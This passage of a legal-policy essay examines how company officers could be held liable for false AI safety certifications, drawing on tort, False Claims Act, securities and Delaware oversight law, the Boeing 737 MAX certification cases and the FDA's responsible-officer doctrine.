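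A university might let students use a model unsupervised in a laboratory because the transparency report says that it passed all twelve tests. If the model's instructions cause an explosion, an injured student could argue that the university relied on the report. Victims of a terrorist who used the model would have a weaker claim, since terrorists do not choose a model for its safety. They would have to find someone else who relied on the report, such as a cloud provider that agreed to host the model.

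This tort covers careless statements as well as deliberate lies, and officers are personally liable for torts they commit at work. A CTO who signed (A) after glancing at twelve ticks would not be guilty of any of the crimes in the previous section, but a jury could find her negligent, which is less fault than any other claim against her requires.

### Suits over lies to a federal agency

Federal law can block a claim that depends on a lie to a federal agency. *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) concerned bone screws that surgeons had used in patients' spines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had twice refused to clear the device for spinal use. The manufacturer and its consultant, Buckman, then obtained clearance by saying the device was for the long bones of the arms and legs. Patients who said the screws had injured them sued Buckman, arguing that the FDA would not have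 cleared the device without the deception.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish fraud, and the Court thought that private suits would interfere with the agency's choices about when to use them. The Court also worried that companies would send the agency large numbers of unnecessary documents to protect themselves against jury verdicts.

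*Buckman* does not protect a developer that lies to California or New York about its own obligations under state law, because a state claim over that lie would not interfere with a federal agency. *Buckman* would matter more if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and developers began filing with the Commerce Department. The bill preserves state laws that apply to everyone, but courts have sometimes found that a state claim conflicts with federal law despite a clause like this.

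The way a plaintiff frames her case could therefore decide it. A claim that the company lied to the Commerce Department, which would otherwise have stopped the model, resembles the one in *Buckman*, while a claim that the company released a dangerous model without testing it is ordinary negligence, with the false filing as only part of the evidence. In *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert* (2006), a federal appeals court allowed a claim of the second kind over a diabetes drug, even though the plaintiffs also had to show fraud on the FDA to get around a Michigan law that protected drug makers. Other appeals courts have disagreed, and the Supreme Court split 4 to 4 when it reviewed the case.

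### Whether a certification protects the company

Certifying that a model is safe, or that the company followed its framework, generally does not protect the company from a negligence suit, even if the certification is true. US courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still decide that a careful company would have done more, and the state AI laws do not change this.

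Legislators can provide stronger protection, but they have usually tied it to a regulator's approval. The Michigan law in *Desiano*, since repealed, protected companies whose drugs the FDA had approved, unless the company had obtained approval by fraud. An AI developer that publishes a report has no comparable approval. The FRONTIER bill would give legal immunity to licensed outside verifiers, but not to the developers they assess.

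A true and specific statement can still help a company. If the company disclosed that the twelfth test ran on an older version, a customer who went ahead anyway will struggle to prove deception. A broad certification such as (C) is less useful, because a plaintiff can quote it to the jury after the accident.

### Government customers

The False Claims Act applies to companies and individuals who knowingly submit a false claim for payment to the federal government or cause someone else to do so. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, so the Act covers some officers who would escape a false-statement prosecution.

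Suppose a federal agency buys access to the model for $20 million and pays in ten instalments. The contract requires the developer to follow its safety framework, but the developer skips the twelfth test. If the court finds the service was worthless to the agency, the damages are $60 million, and ten penalties add at most about $280,000. If the model did most of what the agency wanted, the agency's loss might be only a small part of the price.

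The developer can be liable even if its invoices never mention safety. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a Massachusetts mental health clinic had billed the state's Medicaid programme using codes for qualified professionals, although many of its staff lacked the required licences or supervision. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be fraudulent if it makes specific claims about a service without disclosing that the provider violated an important requirement.

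The Court also called the materiality standard "demanding". A requirement is not material merely because the contract labels it a condition of payment. If the agency keeps paying in full after learning of a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation was not material. A developer that told the agency about the skipped test and still received its usual payment would therefore have a good defence.

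*United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) concerned government health programmes that limited what they would pay for drugs to a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. Whistleblowers said that SuperValu's pharmacies had reported their higher list prices while selling many drugs at a discount. The company argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that its reading was at least reasonable. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a defendant's knowledge depends on what it actually believed at the time, not on what a reasonable person could have believed.

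This makes an ambiguous framework a weaker defence than it is in a criminal case. Under the *Harra* rule, a prosecutor must prove that the statement was false under every reasonable reading of an ambiguous requirement. Under *SuperValu*, if the CTO wrote in an email that the framework required the twelfth test, the company cannot defend itself with a more lenient reading that its lawyers thought of two years later.

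The Act also gives employees a financial reason to report. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. From a $60 million recovery, the engineer who wrote the ticket could receive $9 million to $18 million. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for claims on state money.

### Investors

An investor who relies on a false statement about AI can sue for securities fraud, and so can the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Most AI cases so far have concerned what a product can do or how much it sells, not how dangerous it is.

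Investors' claims can fail even when prosecutors bring criminal charges, as happened with the AI company iLearningEngines. In April 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges against its former chief executive and finance chief. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the indictment accuses them of fabricating "virtually all" of the company's customer relationships and revenue. Three weeks earlier, Miller & Chevalier (2026), the law firm that represented the chief executive, had announced that a federal court had dismissed an investors' lawsuit over the company's reported revenue, with no right to refile. The court found that the investors had not adequately alleged misleading statements or the necessary state of mind. The dismissal does not clear the executives of the criminal charges, which are not themselves proof of guilt.

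Under a 1995 federal law, a private investor's complaint must set out facts that strongly suggest the defendant acted with intent or, in most courts, recklessness. Investors must do this before they can demand the company's internal documents, whereas prosecutors can obtain documents through a grand jury before bringing charges. An investor might know that a transparency report was wrong about the twelfth test, but would usually need a leak to show that the CTO knew it was wrong.

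Unlisted companies can also face these claims. The SEC brought a civil case against the founder of Nate, a private shopping start-up, for allegedly raising over $42 million with misleading statements about its use of AI (SEC, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger*, 2025). He also faces criminal charges, to which he pleaded not guilty (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025). In another case, a jury convicted a businessman of running a $24 million Ponzi scheme that promised investors an "AI supercomputer" for cryptocurrency mining and returns of up to 30% (Tom's Hardware, *Crypto bro faces 280 years in prison for defrauding investors*).

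Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the alleged misconduct at iLearningEngines as conventional accounting and securities fraud. The law firm advises companies to make sure their statements about AI match their internal facts and documents. The CTO's filing would not meet that standard, because one engineer's ticket contradicts it.

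The SEC's case against Boeing is a closer precedent for safety statements. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the company said in a press release that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, Boeing had already found that one of the plane's flight control systems posed a safety problem. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, agreed to pay $1 million. Neither admitted or denied the SEC's findings.

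A signature also matters in private investor suits. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it. An engineer who drafts a safety report for the company to publish is usually not its maker, but a CTO who certifies it in her own name probably is.

The AI laws themselves give investors little protection. Under these laws, a fall in share value does not count towards the property damage that can make a risk catastrophic, so a company does not have to assess the danger that a safety scandal will halve its share price.

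### Shareholders who sue for the company

Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, in which they sue directors or officers on the company's behalf for harming it. Any damages go to the company. A shareholder must normally ask the board to sue first, or show that asking would be pointless because too many directors are implicated.

In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors have a duty of oversight. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Carelessness is not enough to breach the duty, and for years courts dismissed nearly all claims that directors had breached it.

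*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) revived them. Blue Bell, an ice cream company, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed because, according to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Managers had received reports of contamination but had not passed them on to the board. The court reasoned that food safety is "mission critical" for a company that sells only ice cream.

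The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that it treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court refused to dismiss the case against the directors, who then settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

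In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the same court held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. A director's duty covers the whole company, while an officer's generally covers her own area. The court allowed the claim against the former head of human resources to go forward because shareholders alleged that he had ignored warnings about harassment and committed it himself. Five weeks later, it dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem, if imperfectly.

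A court would probably regard catastrophic risk as mission critical for a frontier developer. Testing would fall within the CTO's area, so if she did nothing despite knowing that her staff often reported tests they had not run, a shareholder could argue that she had breached her duty, even if she signed nothing.

The AI laws could make these cases easier to prove. Illinois, like California, requires companies to share employees' safety reports with officers and directors every quarter. From 2028, the annual audit reports required in Illinois must also assess the company's internal controls. These rules should ensure that a board has at least some information, but they also create a dated record of each warning it received.

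Delaware law also addresses fines that are too small to deter false reports. A board might accept a $1 million penalty for a false report that brings a release forward by a week. But directors and officers who knowingly cause their company to break the law for profit act in bad faith, even if the profit exceeds the fine. In practice, it is hard to find a shareholder who will sue them, because many AI developers are private companies whose few large shareholders are on good terms with management. Companies can also reincorporate in another state. Since 2025, Texas has allowed listed companies to require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before bringing a derivative suit, which would be $15 billion in shares at a company worth $500 billion.

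### Who pays in the end

An officer who loses or settles a case often pays nothing herself. The first source of payment is usually indemnification, in which the company covers her legal costs, settlements or penalties. Delaware lets a company indemnify an officer in a suit by outsiders if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed her actions were in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to believe her conduct was unlawful. The company can pay her lawyers while the case continues if she promises to repay the money if it turns out that she doesn't qualify for indemnification.

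The rules on indemnifying officers are stricter for derivative suits, since the company would otherwise pay damages to itself. In these suits, the company can cover an officer's legal costs but generally not the settlement or judgment.

A company's charter can also limit the damages its leaders owe. Delaware has long allowed charters to protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, and in 2022 it extended this to some officers. The protection for officers does not apply to derivative suits and covers only certain positions, such as the chief executive, finance chief and top lawyer. A CTO is not on the list, although she may qualify if she is among the highest-paid executives named in the company's securities filings or has agreed in writing to count as an officer for this purpose. A charter cannot remove liability for bad faith or a deliberate lie.

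Directors' and officers' insurance typically pays individuals when the company cannot or will not indemnify them, and reimburses the company when it does. Policies exclude deliberate fraud and dishonesty, but the exclusion usually applies only after a court decision that can no longer be appealed. Until then the insurer keeps paying, and if the case settles, there may never be such a decision.

In 2015 a Delaware judge found after a trial that two executives of the food company Dole had defrauded shareholders in a buyout, and held them liable for $148 million. The case settled before the judgment became final. One of Dole's insurers refused to contribute, but in *RSUI v. Murdock* (2021) the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the insurer. The court held that the fraud exclusion did not apply without a final decision, and that Delaware's public policy did not forbid insurance for fraud.

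The table shows how this might work for the CTO of a Delaware company. Actual policies and contracts vary.

| Cost to the CTO | Can the company pay? | Does directors' and officers' insurance pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal costs during a case | Yes, if she promises to repay them should she not qualify | Usually |
| Settlement with investors | Yes, if she acted in good faith | Usually |
| Settlement of a derivative suit | Generally no | Usually |
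| Damages to an injured person | Yes, if she acted in good faith | Usually not, because most policies exclude bodily injury |
| SEC penalty in a settlement | Usually no, under the SEC's standard terms | Usually no, for the same reason |
| Fine after a conviction for knowingly lying | No | No |

A company's general liability insurance normally covers injured people's claims, but that coverage may be shrinking. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

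Directors who are not also executives rarely pay damages or legal costs out of their own pockets. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which such directors of US public companies had done so (*Outside Director Liability*, 2006). Executives are more exposed because they are more likely to have known about the problem and to have signed a statement about it.

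Even when the company or an insurer covers an officer's financial liability, she can lose her job and unpaid bonuses, and she must serve any prison sentence herself. In a securities case, the SEC can also ask a court to ban her from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

Indemnification also protects officers only to the extent that the company can pay. Executives of a bankrupt company, such as iLearningEngines, may have to depend on whatever insurance it bought before it failed.

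## Aviation: company staff who certify on the regulator's behalf

The two 737 MAX crashes led to the shareholder suit against Boeing's directors, a criminal charge against the company, the trial of one of its pilots and a securities case against its former chief executive. These cases show who bears the legal consequences when a regulator receives false safety information. They also test an unusual system in which many of the people who check an aircraft design for the US government work for the company that designed it.

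### How an aircraft design gets approved

An airliner cannot enter service in the US until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design by issuing a type certificate. The process has five main steps:

1. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA determines which safety rules the design must meet. If the design has a novel feature that the rules do not cover, the FAA writes "special conditions" for it.
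2. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that it meets each rule, and the FAA reviews the proposal.
3. The manufacturer carries out tests and calculations and submits the results with the design.
4. The manufacturer certifies that it has complied with the rules.
5. The FAA decides whether it agrees, and issues the certificate if it does.

The fourth step comes from section 21.20 of the aviation regulations, which CustomsMobile's *Compliance with applicable requirements* reproduces. The applicant must show how it complied and provide "a statement certifying that the applicant has complied". This statement closely resembles sentence (B), "we complied with our framework", except that the government wrote the rules. The regulation does not specify which officer must sign.

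For the fifth step, the FAA itself must find that the design meets the rules and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its intended category. The second finding is similar to sentence (C), the judgement that a model poses no unreasonable risk. Under aviation law, therefore, the company makes the factual claim and the regulator makes the final judgement about safety, whereas the July version of SB 1047 would have required one officer to certify both.

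The FAA delegates some of its certification findings to people outside its own staff. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), an analysis for Congress, explains that federal aviation agencies have relied on private individuals for inspections and tests since the 1920s. Since 2005 the FAA has also delegated this work to companies under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). A company in the programme sets up a unit of employees who inspect, test and approve parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. They are supposed to do this work independently of the company, although it still pays them. The FAA can withdraw the delegation at any time.

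The main argument for delegation is that the FAA has too few experts to do everything itself. In 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 employees and oversaw about 1,600 manufacturers. The Seattle office that mainly oversaw Boeing's airliners had about 40 employees. The FAA says it has never let companies "self-certify their aircraft", because it supervises the delegated staff and stays directly involved with new technologies. But the programme depends on employees being willing to reject their own employer's work. In a 2016 survey of Boeing's delegated staff, almost 40% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

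### Penalties for false statements to the FAA

For more than thirty years, 14 CFR 21.2 was the main rule on false statements in design applications. It banned fraudulent, intentionally false and, from 2009, misleading statements in applications and in records used to show compliance. It also banned altered documents and fraudulent copies. The FAA could refuse, suspend or revoke an offender's design and production approvals.

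The FAA removed section 21.2 on November 3, 2025, and moved its rules on falsification into a single set that covers most of aviation. FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025) explains the new rules, which treat lies and mistakes differently:

- Section 3.403 bans fraudulent and intentionally false statements, and bans knowingly leaving out a material fact. The FAA can impose a civil penalty or act against any approval that the offender holds.
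- Section 3.405 covers incorrect statements and omissions, including honest ones. The FAA cannot fine anyone under this section, but it can withdraw an approval if the error was material to it.

The FAA originally proposed to prohibit honest errors too, and under its proposal, an error could have put any of a person's approvals at risk. Airlines, pilots and parts suppliers objected that this would punish innocent mistakes and discourage people from reporting safety problems. The FAA agreed to limit the consequences to the approval the error affected, and the holder can apply again with corrected information.

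The new rules no longer mention "misleading" statements. Suppose the CTO worked for an aircraft manufacturer and certified sentence (A), that the tests were run before release, without mentioning that one of them used an older version. Section 21.2 arguably covered her statement even if she did not know this, but she now violates section 3.403 only if she knew. However, the FAA can still withdraw the approval under section 3.405, so the company can lose it without anyone proving that she lied.

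This divides the risk sensibly, but the penalty may be too drastic to use against a large manufacturer, because revoking the type certificate of a common airliner would disrupt airlines around the world. Prosecutors can still use the federal false-statement offence for statements made to the FAA.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Boeing applied in January 2012 for approval of the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could automatically push the nose down.

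On the planes that crashed, MCAS relied on only one of two sensors that measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air. When that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high, MCAS pushed the nose down. If the pilots pulled it back up, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

Boeing first designed MCAS to operate only in rare, high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 it changed the design so that MCAS could also operate at low speeds, such as those shortly after take-off. Two of Boeing's technical pilots dealt with the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides what training pilots need. According to the Justice Department's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021), the conspiracy aimed to defraud this group. JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing over 737 MAX fraud conspiracy* (2021) describes how the group left MCAS out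 of its report on the plane, so the manuals and training materials for US airlines' pilots did not mention it either.

Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the training short. Airlines could switch their 737 pilots to the MAX after a computer course, which was much cheaper than flight simulator training.

Boeing and prosecutors accepted in their later agreement that other Boeing employees had disclosed the change to the FAA engineers who were assessing the design. However, the FAA group that needed this information for the training decision did not have it. The engineer's ticket about the twelfth test poses a similar problem inside the CTO's company.

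It is less clear how well the FAA's engineers understood the system. The FAA notes that its test pilots flew the plane with MCAS before approving it. But a government audit that Elias summarises found that the FAA did not receive a full explanation of how MCAS worked until January 2019, almost two years after certification and three months after the first crash. In September 2016, six months after the redesign, the FAA also delegated to Boeing the approval of the flight control computer, including the MCAS software.

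The FAA made a questionable decision of its own after the first crash. It estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times its acceptable limit of one per ten million. It concluded that Boeing had to redesign the software, but that new instructions to pilots would make the plane safe enough to fly until July 2019. The second crash happened in March 2019, four months before that date.

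### The pilot who lied "unknowingly"

Early in 2016 Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS operated only far outside normal flying conditions, and asked to leave it out of the pilots' manual. That November he saw the system operate at low speed in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them about the change.

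Taken at face value, the message means that Forkner had given the FAA false information but believed it, like the CTO who signed after seeing twelve ticks. He therefore had no guilty mind and, under the rules on false statements described earlier, had committed no crime at that point.

The prosecutors' case depended mainly on the allegation that, after learning the truth, he kept it from the FAA. In January 2017 he reminded the group to delete MCAS from its report and repeated that the system operated far outside normal conditions. That statement was not a lie when he first made it, but repeating it was a lie if he understood by then that it was wrong.

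A federal grand jury indicted him in October 2021 on six counts. Two were for fraud involving aircraft parts, and the judge dismissed them before trial because the law's definition of a "part" did not cover the MCAS software. Legislators who want to apply an older safety law to AI could easily run into the same problem.

The other four counts were for wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property. Prosecutors therefore argued that Forkner had deceived the FAA to get money from Boeing's airline customers, who paid for planes without knowing about the change to MCAS. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign, that his message was about a faulty simulator, and that the government was using him as a scapegoat. In an earlier statement, reported by Deccan Herald, they said he would never put pilots or passengers at risk.

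In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. Juries do not give reasons, so the jurors may have doubted that he knew about the change, or that he was trying to get money from airlines. The verdict does not establish that the information he gave the FAA was true.

The case shows how hard it can be to convict someone even with a written message containing the word "lied". The message was good evidence that Forkner's earlier statement was false. It was weaker evidence that he knew it was false when he made it, since he wrote in the message that he had not known. An AI company's internal messages may contain similar remarks by engineers who have just discovered a mistake. Their actions over the following days will probably matter more than the remarks.

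### Boeing's agreements with prosecutors

In January 2021, nine months before the indictment of Forkner, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept its promises. Boeing admitted responsibility for the two pilots' conduct and agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) gives the breakdown:

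| Payment | Amount | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compensation to airlines | $1.77 billion | 70% |
| Fund for the victims' families | $500 million | 20% |
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | 10% |

The criminal penalty was about 0.24% of Boeing's 2018 revenue of $101 billion, close to the 0.2% of its revenue that a developer at the RAISE Act's revenue threshold could pay for a first false statement about catastrophic risk.

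Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor. According to PubKGroup, they reasoned that the misconduct was not pervasive because specific individuals seemed to be responsible for the concealment. That made it awkward when a jury acquitted Forkner, since Boeing had accepted criminal responsibility for what he and another employee did, and prosecutors never charged the other employee. The results are legally compatible, because the charges were different and Boeing's admission did not bind Forkner. A company may also prefer to settle a case it could win, since a trial is expensive and it could lose government contracts if convicted.

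In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Fortune (2024) reported that the department offered Boeing a choice between pleading guilty and going to trial.

Boeing agreed to plead guilty under a deal that would have required it to pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor (JURIST, *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case*, 2024). Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal on December 5, 2024. He objected to a diversity provision for choosing the monitor and to the small role the deal gave his court in supervising Boeing.

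The rejection did not lead to a tougher deal. In May 2025 the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement that required Boeing to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including another $445 million for the victims' families, according to Fortune (2025). In return, prosecutors would drop the charge. Boeing no longer had to plead guilty, and it could choose its own compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. The department argued that a trial might end in an acquittal and no further punishment.

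O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, because he thought he had no authority to refuse. According to Insurance Journal, he nevertheless said the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

Some of the families appealed and lost. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (March 31, 2026) that it was too late to challenge the 2021 agreement, because Boeing's breach had already released the government from it, and found that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately in 2025. The court had no power to review whether dropping the charge was in the public interest. The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had rejected their challenge as premature in 2023. The court declined to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's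 Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

These rulings leave prosecutors with nearly all the power to decide how a company answers for a false safety statement. O'Connor could reject a guilty plea, but he did not think he could insist on a trial. Victims of an AI accident would probably face the same obstacles if prosecutors settled with the developer.

### What the chief executive said in public

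The SEC (2022) gives details of two of the public statements behind its settlement with Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg.

The first was the press release about the plane's safety that followed the first crash. Muilenburg edited and approved it. It highlighted parts of an Indonesian report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance, but did not mention that Boeing had already started to redesign MCAS.

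The second came about six weeks after the second crash, when Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that there had been no "surprise or gap" in the certification process, and that Boeing had checked again and confirmed that it followed its usual steps. According to the SEC, he knew of information that called parts of this into question. His claim about the process is nearly equivalent to sentence (B), and he made it aloud as the company's most senior officer.

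The SEC found that Boeing and Muilenburg had acted negligently, so it did not need to show that either intended to deceive investors. This helps explain why the SEC case led to a penalty for a senior officer when the criminal investigation did not. Muilenburg's $1 million penalty was less than 2% of the stock and pension benefits he left Boeing with, which were worth about $62 million.

His role in editing the press release connected him to it much as a signature would have. But the SEC could act only because Boeing had misled investors. If a private AI company with no outside investors made the same statements to the public, the SEC would have no case.

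### The 2020 reforms

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 to ensure that the FAA receives important design information and that delegated employees can work without interference.

Manufacturers of large airliners must now disclose safety-critical information about their designs, including how automated flight controls work and how they can fail. They must also disclose any such information they discover later. Under another provision, reproduced by CustomsMobile, the FAA had to require a single document at the start of the certification process for a new version of an existing aircraft, listing all the new systems and planned changes known at the time.

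That list would probably not have been enough for the 737 MAX, because Boeing expanded MCAS four years after applying for certification. The continuing duty to disclose is more useful in this case. Flight manuals must also describe automated flight control systems and explain what to do if they fail, so a technical pilot can no longer persuade the FAA to leave a system like MCAS out of the manual.

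A manufacturer that fails to disclose safety-critical information can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum as in California's SB 53. The Act also allows the FAA to penalise an individual who knowingly makes a false statement about this information on the manufacturer's behalf. If that person holds an airline pilot's certificate, the FAA can revoke it. This would make it easier to punish someone in Forkner's position, because the government would have to prove that he knew the statement was false, but not that there was a scheme to obtain money. The Act does not make his superiors liable for failing to tell him about a redesign.

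The Act makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with delegated staff's work for the FAA. Interference includes "harassment, beratement, or threats" and assigning other duties that get in the way of that work. The FAA must approve each member of the unit and provide its own safety experts as advisers. Under a 2022 policy, companies must investigate every allegation of interference and report the results to the FAA, and delegated employees may speak to FAA officials at any time.

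These protections should help, but they cannot fully remove the conflict of interest when the company still controls an employee's salary and career. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act issued a report with 53 recommendations for Boeing and the FAA. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had made retaliation harder but still possible.

### Who bore the cost

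| Who | Proceeding | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing | Federal criminal charge | Over $3.6 billion in payments and investments under two agreements, no conviction |
| Boeing | SEC case | $200 million |
| Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive | SEC case | $1 million |
| Mark Forkner, chief technical pilot | Criminal trial | Acquitted |
| The other technical pilot | None | Never charged |

Boeing and Muilenburg agreed to pay or invest a total of about $3.8 billion to resolve the government's cases. Muilenburg's share was roughly 0.03%, and Boeing's shareholders bore most of the rest. They also bore the cost of the 20-month grounding, which by common estimates exceeded $20 billion and was probably a stronger deterrent than any of the penalties.

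Prosecutors did not charge any senior officer. They had concluded in 2021 that senior management had not facilitated the deception. If they were right, a chief executive required by law to certify compliance would have signed in good faith and committed no crime. The requirement might still have led him to ask more questions about MCAS before the plane entered service, but the case provides no evidence either way.

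### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator that cannot hire enough experts could also use delegated staff. It could appoint some of a developer's own evaluators to check tests on its behalf, approving each one and banning managers from interfering. The engineer who knew about the twelfth test would then have a duty to tell the regulator. Under SB 53 he has a right to report some problems, but he may reasonably decide that reporting an outdated test is not worth the risk to his career.

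AI developers could also adopt the continuing duty to disclose design changes. Forkner's first statement was wrong because Boeing had changed the software and nobody had told him. AI companies change their models much more often than Boeing changes an airliner, so a test result can be out of date within weeks. A rule could require developers to identify the model version tested and report any later change that might affect the result.

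The biggest difference is that aviation has detailed standards. A delegated employee at Boeing compares a design with government rules that have developed over decades, and the FAA has a numerical limit for acceptable risk. An evaluator at an AI company would mostly check whether the company had followed its own framework. The FAA justifies delegation partly by arguing that company staff can handle routine, well-established tasks while its own experts concentrate on new technology. Few tests for catastrophic AI risk are routine yet, so by the FAA's reasoning an AI regulator should do more of the work itself.

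Special conditions may be a better model for AI. The FAA uses them for designs that its rules did not anticipate, including the electric vertical take-off aircraft described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Certification of Advanced Air Mobility (AAM) Aircraft*. An AI regulator could set requirements for one model with an unusual capability before it had general standards. But this takes time. The FAA spent about five years certifying the 737 MAX, while AI developers often release new models within months of each other.

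The FAA can also withhold or withdraw its approval. California and New York do not approve AI models, so they would have no approval to withhold or withdraw under a rule like section 3.405. A state that discovers an honest but serious error in a transparency report therefore has to rely on fines, which the good-faith exception may rule out.

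## Medicines and medical devices: officers liable by virtue of their position

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a court can convict an officer who had the power to prevent a violation and failed to, even if she knew nothing about it and signed nothing. Under this rule, known as the responsible officer doctrine, Boeing's chief executive might have faced criminal charges if the company had sold food or drugs, even if he had no part in deceiving the regulator. The doctrine exists alongside a system of signed statements much like those in aviation.

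### What companies sign

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on Form 356h. An authorised official certifies that the data have been reviewed and are true and accurate to the best of her knowledge. The form carries a warning that a wilfully false statement is a crime under section 1001, the general federal false-statement law. She also agrees to update the application with new safety information that could affect the drug's warnings. California and New York impose no comparable duty on an AI developer that has published a transparency report.

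Most medical devices that need FDA review go through a shorter process, the 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The bone screws in *Buckman* went through this process. The submitter must state that she believes, to the best of her knowledge, that all the data are "truthful and accurate" and that "no material fact has been omitted".

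The last phrase would be a problem for sentence (A), "the tests in our framework were run before release", because that sentence omits that the twelfth test ran on an older version. But the CTO who saw all twelve tests ticked could still sign honestly, because she vouches only for what she believes.

People at AI companies already sign these statements. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025, and most entered the market through the 510(k) route. Many are programs that help radiologists read scans.

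The European Union also requires a signature for each batch of a medicine. A manufacturer must employ or contract a Qualified Person, usually a pharmacist, chemist or biologist with practical experience of testing medicines. The company cannot sell a batch until this person certifies in a register that the company made and checked it in line with the law and the medicine's authorisation. She can rely on colleagues' work when she certifies a batch. National authorities can suspend her if they open proceedings against her for neglecting her duties.

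A Qualified Person for AI models would probably have caught the problem with the twelfth test. Batch records show which batch the laboratory tested, so a result from a different batch should stand out. However, she would have the same conflict of interest as Boeing's delegated staff, because the company would pay her.

### How the doctrine works

The doctrine goes back to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were misbranded, meaning their labelling was false or misleading, and one was adulterated, which covers contaminated and substandard products. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody claimed he knew of the shipments.

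The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by 5 votes to 4. It reasoned that consumers cannot protect themselves against bad drugs, so Congress had put the risk on people who at least have the opportunity to find out. Anyone with a "responsible share" in the illegal shipment was guilty. The Court declined to list which employees this included, leaving that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

The Supreme Court made the test more precise in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In 1970 the FDA wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 the agency found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse, and some were still there in March 1972. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", and that his head of legal affairs had told him a vice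 president was dealing with Baltimore.

The Court reinstated Park's conviction. The government must prove that a violation occurred, that the officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct it, and that the officer failed to do so. A job title alone is not enough. An officer who delegates a task must still make sure the system works, and the earlier letter about Philadelphia was evidence that Park's system was not working.

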